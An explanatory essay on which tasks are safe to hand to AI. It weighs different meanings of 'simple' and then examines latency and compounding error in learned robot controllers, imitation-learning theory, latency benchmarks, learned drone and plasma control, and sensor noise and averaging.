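# Which Tasks Are Safe to Automate with AI: Simple Tasks, Real-Time Control and the Characteristics That Matter

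## The question, and what "simple" can mean

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine. For most of its history, machines followed rules written in advance, so engineers automated the tasks whose rules they could write. Software that learns from examples has widened the range of tasks that can be automated, and companies now use it to sort documents, write programs, move goods around warehouses and drive taxis. People disagree about which of these jobs it should do first. A common answer is that AI should do simple tasks where mistakes do little harm, and that work such as driving, where a machine has to interpret noisy sensor data and react immediately around people, should wait.

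That may well be right, but it depends on what "simple" means. People use the word in several ways, and a task that is simple in one of them can be dangerous in another.

### Thermostats, lifts and cars

A thermostat reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions is its controller. In an old thermostat, the controller is little more than a strip of metal that bends as it warms. Switching the heating on or off changes the room's temperature, so each action the controller takes affects its next reading. This is called a feedback loop, and it lets the room return to the set temperature after somebody opens a window.

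A lift also has a controller, which reads the cabin's position, the state of the doors and the buttons passengers have pressed, and drives a motor. This loop runs faster than the thermostat's and people stand inside the machine, but engineers could still write the rules by hand because the cabin can only go up, go down or stay where it is.

A driverless car's controller takes in camera images, often with radar and laser measurements, and controls the steering and braking. Turning the wheel changes what the cameras see, and other drivers and pedestrians respond to the car, so the feedback loop includes their decisions. Nobody has written rules that reliably distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post in all lighting and clothing, so developers use a learned system, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

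Not every learned system is a controller. A program that sorts invoices may have learned from thousands of examples, but how it sorts one invoice doesn't change the next one.

How hard a control task is also depends on where the machine has to do it. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions, including places, speeds and weather, in which its designers intend it to work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, used trains to illustrate this in IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* (2017). Driverless trains already ran at many airports, on a few kilometres of track with no outside vehicles or people on it. Brooks put them at about level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation, at which the vehicle does all the safety-critical driving within certain areas and weather conditions. Level 5 would require matching a human driver in every scenario.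 A train would have to run over level crossings, or along streets shared with cars and pedestrians, and Brooks knew of nobody even proposing to test that.

### Who makes the case, and what they claim

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Four Management Lessons From Self-Driving Cars* states the proposal most directly. It breaks driving into parts that are each difficult alone (sensing the surroundings, reacting to rapid change, controlling precise physical movement) and adds that mistakes can be dire. About 40,200 people died on American roads in the year before the article appeared, almost all of them in crashes involving human drivers, who were the most intelligent drivers then available. Office work has few of these difficulties. Automating document drafting requires fewer technical advances than automating driving and, according to the article, carries less risk. The article advises managers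 to find the simple part of a job and give it to AI, using AI to assist people rather than replace them.

As machines take over the easy parts of a job, the harder parts remain, so early progress is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. The article also makes this point, but its own advice tends to obscure it.

Brooks makes a different claim, about time and conditions. He expects driverless cars to arrive and says he is enthusiastic about them in the long run, but he disputes that they can soon replace human drivers one for one on unmodified streets. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), he describes driving from his garage in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to the end of his one-way street, where roadworks had closed the only street he could legally turn into. His only lawful option was to stop. Instead, he drove the wrong way down a one-way street, as most people would have. Cases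 like this are rare on any given trip but happen constantly across a city.

Two years later, a reader offered Brooks a motorway ride in a self-steering Tesla as evidence of how far the technology had come. Brooks replied in the comments under *AGI Has Been Delayed* that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". He expected early deployments to stay in limited areas, usually closed ones, where a vehicle that can't handle a situation can simply stop. This is the strongest part of his case, and it concerns the operating domain much more than driving itself.

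The same post argues, more boldly, that a machine with human-level general intelligence would have to be able to drive, so if driving without restrictions is decades away, general intelligence is at least as far off. This follows from the definition of general intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that programming or bookkeeping will be automated only after driving. A machine can be better than people at those tasks and still drive very badly.

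An essay that drew some attention in the autumn of 2021 judged machine learning tasks by their usefulness. *Machine Learning You Can Get Excited About* (2021), a reply by somebody who works on the kind of project the essay criticised, reports its thesis that the industry should concentrate on "boring" machine learning, meaning tasks that people are not innately good at, such as analysing vast databases or modelling complicated three-dimensional structures. No person can search millions of variables for the strongest correlation, for example. The essay argued that computer vision and language offered less, because people already see and write well. A machine that imitates them enters a large but limited market, and better infrastructure might eventually make it redundant.

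The part about language has aged badly. Language models have become products with enormous revenues, and methods first built for text have turned out to work on protein structures and other data that no human reads naturally. The other half of the essay holds up better. It recommends starting with what people find close to impossible, whereas MIT Sloan Management Review tells managers to start with the simple parts of people's jobs. Neither approach would start with anything like driving, though for different reasons.

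In its strongest form, the proposal is that the same engineering effort does more good and less harm on tasks where the system has time to compute, its inputs are clean, and somebody can repair its mistakes. There are many such tasks, and under this proposal developers should work through them before putting learned systems in control of fast machines around the public. The tasks don't have to be easy for people.

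### Four meanings of "simple"

A task may be simple because a person finds it easy, or because it is short and so has fewer steps to get wrong. A system that gets each of 100 independent steps right 99% of the time will complete all of them correctly in only about 37% of attempts. People also call a task simple when its environment is orderly, so that the inputs come in a limited number of forms and don't change while the system is handling them. Sometimes they mean that mistakes do little harm or are easy to correct.

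A task that is simple in one of these senses is often simple in the others, which is probably why people use one word for all of them. The ratings below are judgements about ordinary versions of five tasks, and some could be different in a particular office or city.

| Task | Easy for a person | Short | Orderly environment | Forgiving of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting invoices | Yes, if dull | Yes, seconds each | Mostly; layouts vary, but the page holds still | Usually, until a wrong payment goes out |
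| Running a lift | Yes | Yes, about a minute a trip | Yes, apart from the doorway | Only in part: a wrong floor is a nuisance, moving with the doors open can kill |
| Folding laundry | Yes | Yes, a minute or so a garment | No; cloth can take almost any shape | Yes |
| Driving in a city | Yes, after practice | No; decisions follow one another for the whole trip | No | No |
| Deleting old files | Yes | Yes | Yes; every file has an exact name and date | No, unless a backup exists |

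The first column doesn't help in choosing among the five tasks, because all of them are easy for a person, including the one that some of the world's best-funded engineering teams have spent years working on.

If "simple" means short and orderly, deleting old files is simpler than folding laundry, but it is less safe to automate. A few lines of code can delete files, while folding laundry is still a problem for researchers. A robot that folds badly leaves a badly folded shirt, whereas a program with a slightly wrong rule for which files are old can destroy a company's records in seconds, without controlling anything physical. MIT Sloan Management Review's assumption that desk work is both easier and less risky than driving is true of drafting a memo, but not of desk work in general.

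The lift is a counterexample to the rule from the other direction. Some of its possible errors are fatal, yet people ride in automatic lifts all day without thinking about it. An unforgiving task can be a good candidate for automation when the environment is orderly enough for engineers to check the controller's behaviour in advance, and when separate brakes can catch what they missed. City driving is a poor test of the proposal because it is not short, orderly or forgiving, so success or failure in automating it can't show which of the three characteristics was responsible.

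### Moravec's paradox, then and now

People badly misjudge which tasks will be easy for a machine. The classic explanation is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who set it out in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that laboratories in the early 1970s connected cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs. These programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year student, but the best of them took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Twenty years later, his university had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

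His explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has favored animals that see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both extremely efficiently, and people don't notice the skill because everybody has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are bad at it in absolute terms, but they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

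Moravec tried to quantify the gap. He estimated from the retina's nerve circuits that matching the retina's work would take a billion computations per second, and matching the whole brain's would take ten trillion. By his reckoning, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. These figures are rough because he scaled them up from one thin layer of tissue, and the evolutionary explanation is hard to test. The ordering of the tasks is better supported because it is based on what the robots did.

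He predicted that the first generation of general-purpose robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010. He thought a billion operations per second would be enough for them to clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients, given suitable software. Ordinary phones passed that speed long ago, but the robots have not appeared, so a lack of computing power was not the only obstacle.

By 2026 one half of the paradox has weakened a good deal. Moravec complained that AI programs had no common sense, and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, a mistake language models don't make. When Brooks first tried ChatGPT on a programming problem, it produced plausible names for library functions that did not exist. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, even Brooks (2026), who is hard to impress, credits specialised coding assistants with real progress over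 the past year or so, in a field he calls narrow but important.

Brooks has hardly changed his view of robot bodies. He writes that humanoid robots in company videos mostly pinch objects between two surfaces, too slowly to be useful. He has seen none of them do what human hands do routinely, such as handling several small objects at once or grasping something out of sight. When the public can watch in person, he writes, a remote human operator controls the hands. His mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, adds that no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and that nobody has a dependable demonstration of even one task in the physical care of old people, such as helping somebody out of bed.

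Brooks's list deserves some caution because he has built and sold robots for decades and has a public record of sceptical forecasts to defend. The list also counts missing demonstrations and doesn't measure success rates, so it can show that robots' manual skills lag behind AI's coding ability, but not by how much.

His own products also show that the line between safe and unsafe automation does not run between software and machinery. One company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Another has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America which, he says, run without any remote staff. These machines sense, move and share space with people, and they work, but their jobs are limited and their mistakes do little harm. A vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg backs off and tries again, and a worker who dislikes where a warehouse robot is heading can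 take hold of it and push it somewhere else. Waymo's taxis do much more, carrying passengers through several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, though remote staff advise them when they get stuck.

### The characteristics that matter

It is more useful to ask what makes an error likely in a given task, and what makes it serious. Feedback affects both, because a controller's small mistake can put it in a situation that it handles worse. This cannot happen to a program working through a fixed pile of invoices. Sensing matters because a system can misidentify what is in front of it. The file deleter reads exact dates, while a car has to detect a cyclist from blurred pixels in the rain. The time available to recover matters too, since a badly folded shirt can be folded again, but there may be no time to correct a missed red light. People add difficulty because they react to the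 machine, sometimes helpfully and sometimes to test it. The last characteristic is predictability, meaning whether the person who hands over the task can tell in advance which cases the system will get wrong. Somebody who knows that an invoice sorter makes mistakes on handwriting can check the handwritten invoices, but if its errors could be anywhere, the only safe option is to check every invoice.

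## Feedback loops: how error and delay build up

A program that sorts invoices can spend a second or a minute on each one, because the invoice doesn't change in the meantime. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 14 metres every second, so a decision to brake that would have been right a second ago may now be useless. Driving is a real-time task, meaning that the world keeps changing while the system computes and a late answer can be wrong. Latency is the time between an event and the system's response.

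Feedback and time pressure are separate difficulties, although they often occur together. An AI system that writes software works in a feedback loop, since each edit changes the code it reads next, and a bad early decision can spoil an hour of later work. But the code doesn't change while the system computes, and the system can run tests or go back to an earlier version. A scanner on a parcel conveyor has to read each label before the parcel has gone past, but misreading one label doesn't affect the next. Both difficulties are present for a self-driving car or a robot that handles moving objects, and an error can grow before the first correction takes effect.

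### How delay turns correction into oscillation

A shower with long pipes shows how delay makes errors build up. Someone turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded a few seconds later. Each turn was a reasonable response to the water they felt, but that water had left the boiler some time before.

The same thing happens in a simple controller. Suppose a robot's hand is a distance x from where it should be, and the controller moves it back at a speed of k times that distance. If the controller responds instantly, the error obeys dx/dt = −kx. It shrinks smoothly for any positive k, and a larger k only makes it shrink faster. With a latency of T seconds, the controller responds to the error as it was T seconds ago:

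dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

For example, a hand might start 1 cm off target with a latency of 0.2 seconds. With k at 5 per second, the hand moves at 5 cm per second for the first 0.2 seconds because the controller is still using the original 1 cm reading. The hand reaches the target in that time but keeps going, because the next readings were taken while it was still approaching. It overshoots by 0.5 cm, swings back past the target by about a quarter of a centimetre, and settles. With k at 10, the hand moves 2 cm before the first new reading takes effect. It swings out to 1.5 cm on the far side of the target, then to about 2.1 cm on the near side, and each later swing is larger.

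The boundary between these outcomes is a steady oscillation. Substituting x = cos(ωt) into the equation shows that this requires ω to equal k and the latency to be a quarter of the oscillation's period, which means kT = π/2. The loop is stable only when kT is below that, so k must stay below about 7.9 per second at a latency of 0.2 seconds, and below about 3.1 per second at 0.5 seconds. To avoid any overshoot, kT has to stay below about 0.37, which allows a k of only about 1.8 per second at a latency of 0.2 seconds.

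Every step from the event to the motor's response adds to T, including the camera's exposure, any smoothing of noisy readings, the computation and the time the motor takes to respond. A learned system that is more accurate but slower can therefore make the whole machine perform worse.

So far the error has stayed put when the controller did nothing. Some errors grow by themselves, as when a broom balanced on a palm starts to tip. If the error grows at rate a, the equation becomes:

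dx/dt = a · x(t) − k · x(t − T)

Now k has to be larger than a, or the correction never catches up, but latency still limits how large it can be. With a latency of 0.2 seconds and a at 2 per second, any k between 2 and about 6.6 works. With a at 4, the range shrinks to between 4 and about 5.5. With a at 5, no amount of proportional correction can stabilise the loop. In general, aT must be below 1, which means the error must grow by a factor of less than about 2.7 during the delay.

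These are idealised cases. A controller with a good model of the machine can do better than simple proportional correction by predicting what the error will be when its command takes effect, but it then depends on the model being right. Machines with inertia usually have tighter limits.

### Compounding error in systems that imitate

The controllers above follow a rule that an engineer chose, and their only flaw is the delay. Learned systems can go wrong in a feedback loop even without a delay.

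Developers often train robots and driving systems by imitation. An expert, usually a person, performs the task many times, and the system learns to predict the expert's action from the sensor recordings. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into. A small mistake takes the machine slightly outside those situations, where its predictions are worse, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. This problem is called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) traces it to ordinary machine learning's assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed source, an assumption that fails in a feedback loop.

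In the same year, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the bound that later work starts from. Suppose a system chooses the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert visits, and each of the task's H steps adds at most one unit of loss if it goes wrong. The system's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most about εH², and never by more than H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if the system never recovers, it incurs a loss on all the remaining H − t + 1 steps.

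With an error rate of one in 10,000, a 100-step task loses about half a step on average by this reckoning, and a 1,000-step task loses about 48. The task is ten times longer, but the loss is nearly a hundred times larger. At the same error rate, 1,000 unconnected invoices would produce a tenth of an error on average.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, known as DAgger, is to let the learned system run, ask the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. This directly teaches the system to recover from its own mistakes, but it requires an expert who will keep answering questions and a machine whose mistakes during training won't do serious harm.

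How much DAgger helps depends on what theorists call recoverability, the most that one wrong action can worsen the outcome if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When this figure is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task, H, the guaranteed limit on DAgger's error grows with H rather than H². Drifting within a wide lane is recoverable in this sense, but driving off a bridge isn't, whatever the training method.

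The quadratic bound turned out to be unnecessarily pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a system more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the system uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, the gap between the system's reward and the expert's grows only in proportion to H. If the total reward for the task is fixed however long it is, the gap doesn't grow with H at all. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had proved that no algorithm can beat the quadratic rate without additional assumptions, and sharing parameters across steps is one such assumption.

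Foster and colleagues also tested this by training imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Performance relative to the expert stayed level or improved slightly as the task got longer. Their simplified tests on language generation gave broadly similar results, with more exceptions.

This is good news for work made up of discrete choices, such as writing text or calling software functions, because a system that picks from a list can exactly match the expert's choice on nearly every step.

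### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value in a range, and a learned system almost never produces exactly the expert's value. Even if it gets very close, it fails at every step when judged by exact matches. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue that the milder results depend on exact matching and so don't apply to continuous actions like steering, where they prove that compounding error can grow exponentially.

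The result is surprising because its assumptions are so favourable. The expert behaves smoothly and deterministically. The machine is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. The learner has noise-free recordings of the expert, but doesn't know exactly how the machine responds to commands and can't experiment. The learned controller has to be "simple", meaning that it responds smoothly to the current state only, and any randomness in it is the same in every state.

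Under these assumptions, there are tasks on which a system can learn to predict the expert's actions with a small error, but its error when it runs the machine for H steps is at least proportional to 1.05^H times that amount, until it reaches a ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 at 100 steps and over 17,000 at 200. The 1.05 comes from the tasks built for the proof and is not a constant of real robots. If the machine is unstable when left alone, the multiplier can be 2^H, which passes 1,000 after ten steps. This second result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, however complicated its controller.

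The proof uses two machines that look the same in the recordings. They respond differently to a disturbance in one particular direction, but the expert never strays that way, so the recordings don't show the difference. A learner that makes even a small error in that direction has to guess how to correct it.

At one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the error in the missing direction by 1.5 + g on the first machine and by −0.875 + g on the second, where g is how strongly the learned controller reacts to that error. The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires g to be between −2.5 and −0.5 on the first machine and between −0.125 and 1.875 on the second. No value of g satisfies both, and even the best compromise lets the error grow by about 19% per step on either machine.

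Both machines are stable on their own, so a controller that did nothing would be safe, but it wouldn't be imitating the expert. On the first machine, copying the expert in the direction the recordings cover cancels the coupling that kept the machine stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task of this type. As training went on, the imitator's predictions on held-out recordings improved while its control of the machine got worse. Random commands that ignored the state avoided the exponential growth and eventually beat every learned controller. Prediction accuracy was therefore a poor guide to control performance in this task, although Simchowitz and colleagues had designed it to be hard in this way.

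They also found several ways out, and each drops one of the assumptions:

- A controller with memory can see how the machine responded to its last command and work out which machine it has.
- One that alternates between two opposite corrections, or picks between them at random, will sooner or later use the one that cancels the error. This works on a stripped-down version with one dimension, where the only unknown is a sign.
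- A controller that reacts very differently to slightly different states can achieve the same without randomness.
- If the expert's recordings are "well-spread", so that they cover the surroundings of the usual path in every direction, ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth.

In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than plain imitation. These controllers generate an action by gradually refining random noise, so they can represent several different responses to one situation. Executing several actions in a row without checking the sensors improved the results further.

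The well-spread condition is the most useful of these for choosing tasks, because developers can often arrange it. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the expert's commands during some demonstrations, so that the recordings included small disturbances and the expert's recovery from them. On simulated running and humanoid robots, this worked about as well as repeatedly asking the expert for corrections, and sometimes better. They also prove that adding noise this way prevents exponential growth in error when the machine is unstable by itself but stable under the expert's control. The method requires deliberately disturbing a machine while an expert controls it, which is easy with a robot arm at a bench but much harder to justify with a car in traffic.

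### Action chunking, and why it might work

Many current robots use action chunking, in which the controller predicts the next ten or so movements from a camera image and carries out several of them before it uses a new image. It seems odd that using the sensors less often helps, since feedback is supposed to correct errors.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tests the common explanation that fewer predictions mean fewer opportunities for error to compound. Zhang and colleagues argue more specifically that if the machine is stable without feedback from the learned system, a disturbance fades during each chunk, and long enough chunks prevent error from growing exponentially. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast conventional controller drives the arm to whatever position the learned system requests. How stiffly that controller pulls the arm towards the requested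 position also affects how imitation errors spread, according to the analysis in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026).

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) complicates both explanations. It derives an upper limit on compounding error that grows as (k + 1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions over H steps. With each step, the limit grows by a factor of 2 for single actions, about 1.5 for chunks of four and about 1.3 for chunks of eight. But a controller that acts on old observations, without chunks, achieves the same reduction. At least for smooth, deterministic machines, the benefit seems to come from predicting the expert's actions from earlier states, and chunking is one way to do that.

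Whichever explanation is right, a machine using this method can't respond to anything new while it is in the middle of a chunk. That matters for a bowl on a moving tray, though hardly at all for one standing on a table.

### Measuring latency on robots

Until recently there was little systematic evidence on how much latency harms a learned robot's performance. Popular benchmarks use scenes in which nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so a slow system takes longer but fails no more often. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses moving targets and varies latency separately from everything else.

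They tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The three models were π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, all with publicly released weights, and each succeeded about 97% of the time in the original scenes, where nothing moves. In simulation, a robot arm had to do one of four tasks:

- drop a package into a moving basket (release)
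- put a bowl down on a moving plate (set-down)
- pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet (grasping)
- pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet (drawer opening)

The targets followed closed loops at constant speeds between 0.001 and 0.2 metres per second. The arm received 20 commands per second and carried out five actions from each prediction. Wen and colleagues added latencies from 0 to 250 milliseconds in steps of 50, and ran each combination 200 times. They extended the deadline to make up for time spent waiting, so a slow system couldn't fail just by running out of time.

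With an almost stationary target, 200 milliseconds of latency changed π0.5's success by only a few percentage points on any task. With the target moving at 0.1 metres per second, about a tenth of strolling pace, 100 milliseconds cut its success at set-down from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at grasping fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

Latency hurt performance because the arm acted on outdated camera images and stopped while it waited for the next prediction. Outdated images mattered most where the task needed precision. The bowl had to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moved 2 cm during an extra 200 milliseconds. The basket's opening was 12.2 cm wide, so the same shift rarely mattered. The pauses were a problem when the arm had to keep up with a moving object. At 200 milliseconds, they reduced the arm's average speed of approach to the basket by 34%, and the gripper couldn't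 keep up with the moving drawer.

Wen and colleagues predicted success fairly well, with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points for π0.5, by treating latency as if it made the target faster. For each task, they fitted one sensitivity to outdated images and another to pauses. The last column below is calculated from those sensitivities for a latency of 200 milliseconds with pauses.

| Task | What latency mainly did to π0.5 | Equivalent increase in target speed |
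|---|---|---|
| Release | Pauses slowed the arm | about 1.6 times |
| Set-down | Both outdated images and pauses | about 1.9 times |
| Grasping | Outdated images spoiled the aim | about 1.5 times |
| Drawer opening | Pauses broke the continuous pull | about 2.1 times |

In asynchronous execution, the arm carries on with the previous chunk while the model computes the next one, so it doesn't have to stop and wait. In the release task at 0.1 metres per second and 200 milliseconds of latency, this raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% and MolmoAct2's from 57.0% to 92.0%. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30.0% to 32.0%, but it had a different weakness. Moving the basket to new starting positions had already cut its success rate to 52%, even with almost no motion and no latency.

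Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but the robot still acts on delayed images. With a latency of 50 milliseconds, π0.5 could update its plan at every control step, and its success rate at setting objects down on a plate moving at 0.125 metres per second rose from 51.5% to 70.0%. At 200 milliseconds, neither form of asynchronous execution consistently restored the success lost on set-down and grasping.

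Two checks support the main finding. In a second simulator, Wen and colleagues tested DynamicVLA, a model trained on moving objects. Its grasping success fell to half when objects moved at 0.080 metres per second, and a latency of 240 milliseconds lowered that speed to 0.047. They also tested MolmoAct2 on a real arm, with five attempts per setting. It succeeded every time on still targets. When a small bag moved at 0.02 metres per second, it picked up and delivered the bag in three of five attempts with a latency of 267 milliseconds and in none with 467. Five attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, but the decline at higher latency matches the simulations.

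Other problems sometimes mattered more than latency. The three main models had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, and they moved the arm at nearly the same speed however fast the target moved. Even with no latency, π0.5 succeeded in 93.0% to 98.5% of attempts on almost stationary targets but in only 5.0% to 46.0% on the fastest targets. Training on moving targets would probably reduce that drop.

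### Making slow models react faster

A machine's reaction time is longer than the time its model takes to compute, because an event that happens just after the model has started on an image has to wait for the next one. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average reaction time for a model that takes L seconds and a robot that then executes a chunk lasting E seconds. It is 1.5L + 0.5E if the robot pauses between chunks and L + 0.5E if it doesn't. For a latency of 100 milliseconds and chunks of 250 milliseconds, the averages are 275 and 225 milliseconds. Asynchronous execution, which removes the pauses, makes the motion much smoother but here saves only 50 milliseconds of reaction time. As a rough comparison, using 275 milliseconds as the delay T in the first stability rule would cap the correction rate at about 5.7 per second.

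Lu and colleagues' method produces the first action of each chunk in one refinement step instead of the standard method's ten, and sends it to the robot while the model works on the remaining actions. They demonstrated it on a robot that plays table tennis.

Other groups have split the model into a large, slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small, fast part that turns the large part's latest output into movement. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that without the split, the control rate fell from 9.7 to 4.1 updates per second as the language part of the model grew from 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, while with the split it stayed at 20 for every size. On a real humanoid, the split version completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place attempts and the ordinary version completed 16. Most of the team work at XPENG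 Robotics, which builds humanoids, and they were testing their own design.

*Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar split to an existing model called UniVLA. The split raised UniVLA's rate from 3.4 to 35.6 predictions per second, and its average success over six real tasks from 78.3% to 93.3%. Speed helps a good model on tasks that need it, but it doesn't make up for wrong predictions. The unsplit π0.5 scored 95.0% on the same tasks, while another system that ran faster than the split UniVLA scored only 40.0%. In a simulation where objects stayed still, the split slightly reduced UniVLA's success.

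The fast half still works from an old interpretation of the scene. That is fine when the instruction is to pick up a toy car, because the interpretation stays correct. It is more worrying when the meaning of the scene can change in a fraction of a second, such as when a parked car's door starts to open.

### Where feedback has worked

Feedback can keep errors much smaller than they would be without it. A car at 70 km/h whose heading is off by half a degree drifts sideways by about 17 cm every second, and would leave its lane within several seconds if nobody corrected it. A driver or a lane-keeping system corrects the drift without having to identify its cause. A controller can be fairly inaccurate and still work if its corrections are in the right direction and arrive in time.

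Learned controllers have also succeeded at very fast tasks that leave little room for error. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described Swift, a drone that raced three human champions using only its own camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races. Its latency was about 40 milliseconds, well below a human pilot's. By the first stability rule, a 40-millisecond delay would allow a correction rate of up to 39 per second. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, on a course its developers had not built.

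Plasma control is faster still. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. A vertically stretched plasma moves up or down at a growing speed unless the magnets push it back. This is the self-growing error from the second equation, so the controller has to correct it quickly. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave et al., 2022) reports that a learned controller set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils on a Swiss tokamak 10,000 times per second. It held the plasma in several different shapes and, in one experiment, held two separate plasmas at once. In 2024, Seo and colleagues used a learned controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to anticipate a type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

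These successes show that learned systems can handle fast feedback, but the tasks had several advantages that most physical work lacks.

Swift and the Swiss controller learned by trial and error in simulators, so their training included the consequences of their own mistakes. Training a controller to imitate an expert who never makes those mistakes leaves out those consequences. Learning in a simulator only works if the simulator is close to reality. Engineers know the equations well for both a quadcopter and the magnetic behaviour of a plasma, and Kaufmann and colleagues used recordings of real flights to correct errors in their simulator. Degrave and colleagues trained their controller to avoid conditions where they didn't trust the simulator. DIII-D has run for decades, so its controller could rely on data from past experiments instead.

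Failures also did little damage. A simulated drone can crash millions of times without breaking anything, and a real crash breaks some propellers. On a small research tokamak, losing the plasma ends an experiment that would have lasted only a couple of seconds anyway. On a fusion power plant, it could damage the machine, so people would need far stronger evidence before letting the same controller run.

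The goals were also easy to score. A drone either passes through the next gate or doesn't, and engineers can calculate how far a plasma is from the required shape. The operating domain was narrow too. Swift flew a known course and had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can often keep racing after one.

City driving has some of these advantages. Developers can simulate the car itself accurately, and they have enormous amounts of recorded driving. They are much less able to simulate how a particular cyclist will respond to a particular car, and a crash on a public street is far more serious than broken propellers. A robot that helps an old person out of bed presents the same problems, though it moves much more slowly than a racing drone.

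## Sensor noise, missing views and unfamiliar conditions

A feedback loop can correct only the errors that its sensors detect. The equations for the robot hand used an exact but delayed value for the hand's distance from its target. Measurements on real machines can be wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one kind of error can be useless or harmful for another.

### How sensor readings go wrong

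Suppose a delivery robot uses a laser to measure its distance from a kerb. Repeated measurements of the same distance will scatter a little, some too long and some too short, which is called random noise. A shared error is one that many readings have in common. For example, if the laser is mounted at a slight tilt, every measurement is off in the same direction, and a tilt of one degree moves the beam by nearly 90 centimetres at a range of 50 metres. Glare from a low sun can also cause a shared error by spoiling the images from several cameras at once.

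A sensor may also provide no useful reading because mud covers it, a wire has broken or a parked van blocks its view. Software can respond sensibly only if it treats this as a missing reading rather than an empty road. No sensor on a car can detect a child standing behind a van, so the car should slow down when its view is blocked. With half a second of latency and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 9 metres from 30 km/h.

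A system can misinterpret a good sensor reading. Given a sharp image of somebody pushing a bicycle, a learned system may still classify the person as a cyclist or a vehicle. This happens more often in unfamiliar conditions, where inputs differ from those the system was trained on. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

### What averaging can fix

Averaging several readings works well against random noise. Suppose each reading has a typical error of s, and the errors of any two readings have a correlation of r. Adding up N errors gives N variance terms of s² and N(N − 1) covariance terms of r·s². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average:

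s² · (r + (1 − r)/N)

Taking more readings shrinks the part divided by N, but not the r in front. If s is 1 metre and the errors are independent, 100 readings reduce the typical error to 0.10 metres. If r is 0.2, 100 readings reduce it to about 0.46 metres, which is less of a reduction than five independent readings would give, and a million readings would still leave about 0.45. A tilted laser adds the same error to every reading, so averaging doesn't reduce that error at all.

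Some correlation between errors is normal, because successive images share the same lens, light and software. Averaging over time also adds latency. If a camera takes ten images per second, the average of the last 100 describes the scene as it was about five seconds ago. That delay is acceptable for a thermostat but too long for driving a car.

Averaging can make things worse when a sensor has failed. If one sensor is right and another is wrong by 21 degrees, their average is wrong by 10.5 degrees. With three sensors, a controller can use the middle reading and ignore a single wrong one, as long as the other two are roughly right.

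### False alarms and missed dangers

A controller that checks for rare events many times a second can also produce far more false alarms than real ones. A camera system running at 10 frames per second processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly reports an obstacle in one frame out of 10,000, it produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. A car that braked hard each time would be unpleasant for its passengers and dangerous for anyone following. If real emergencies happened once in 100 hours of driving, there would be 360 false alarms for each real emergency.

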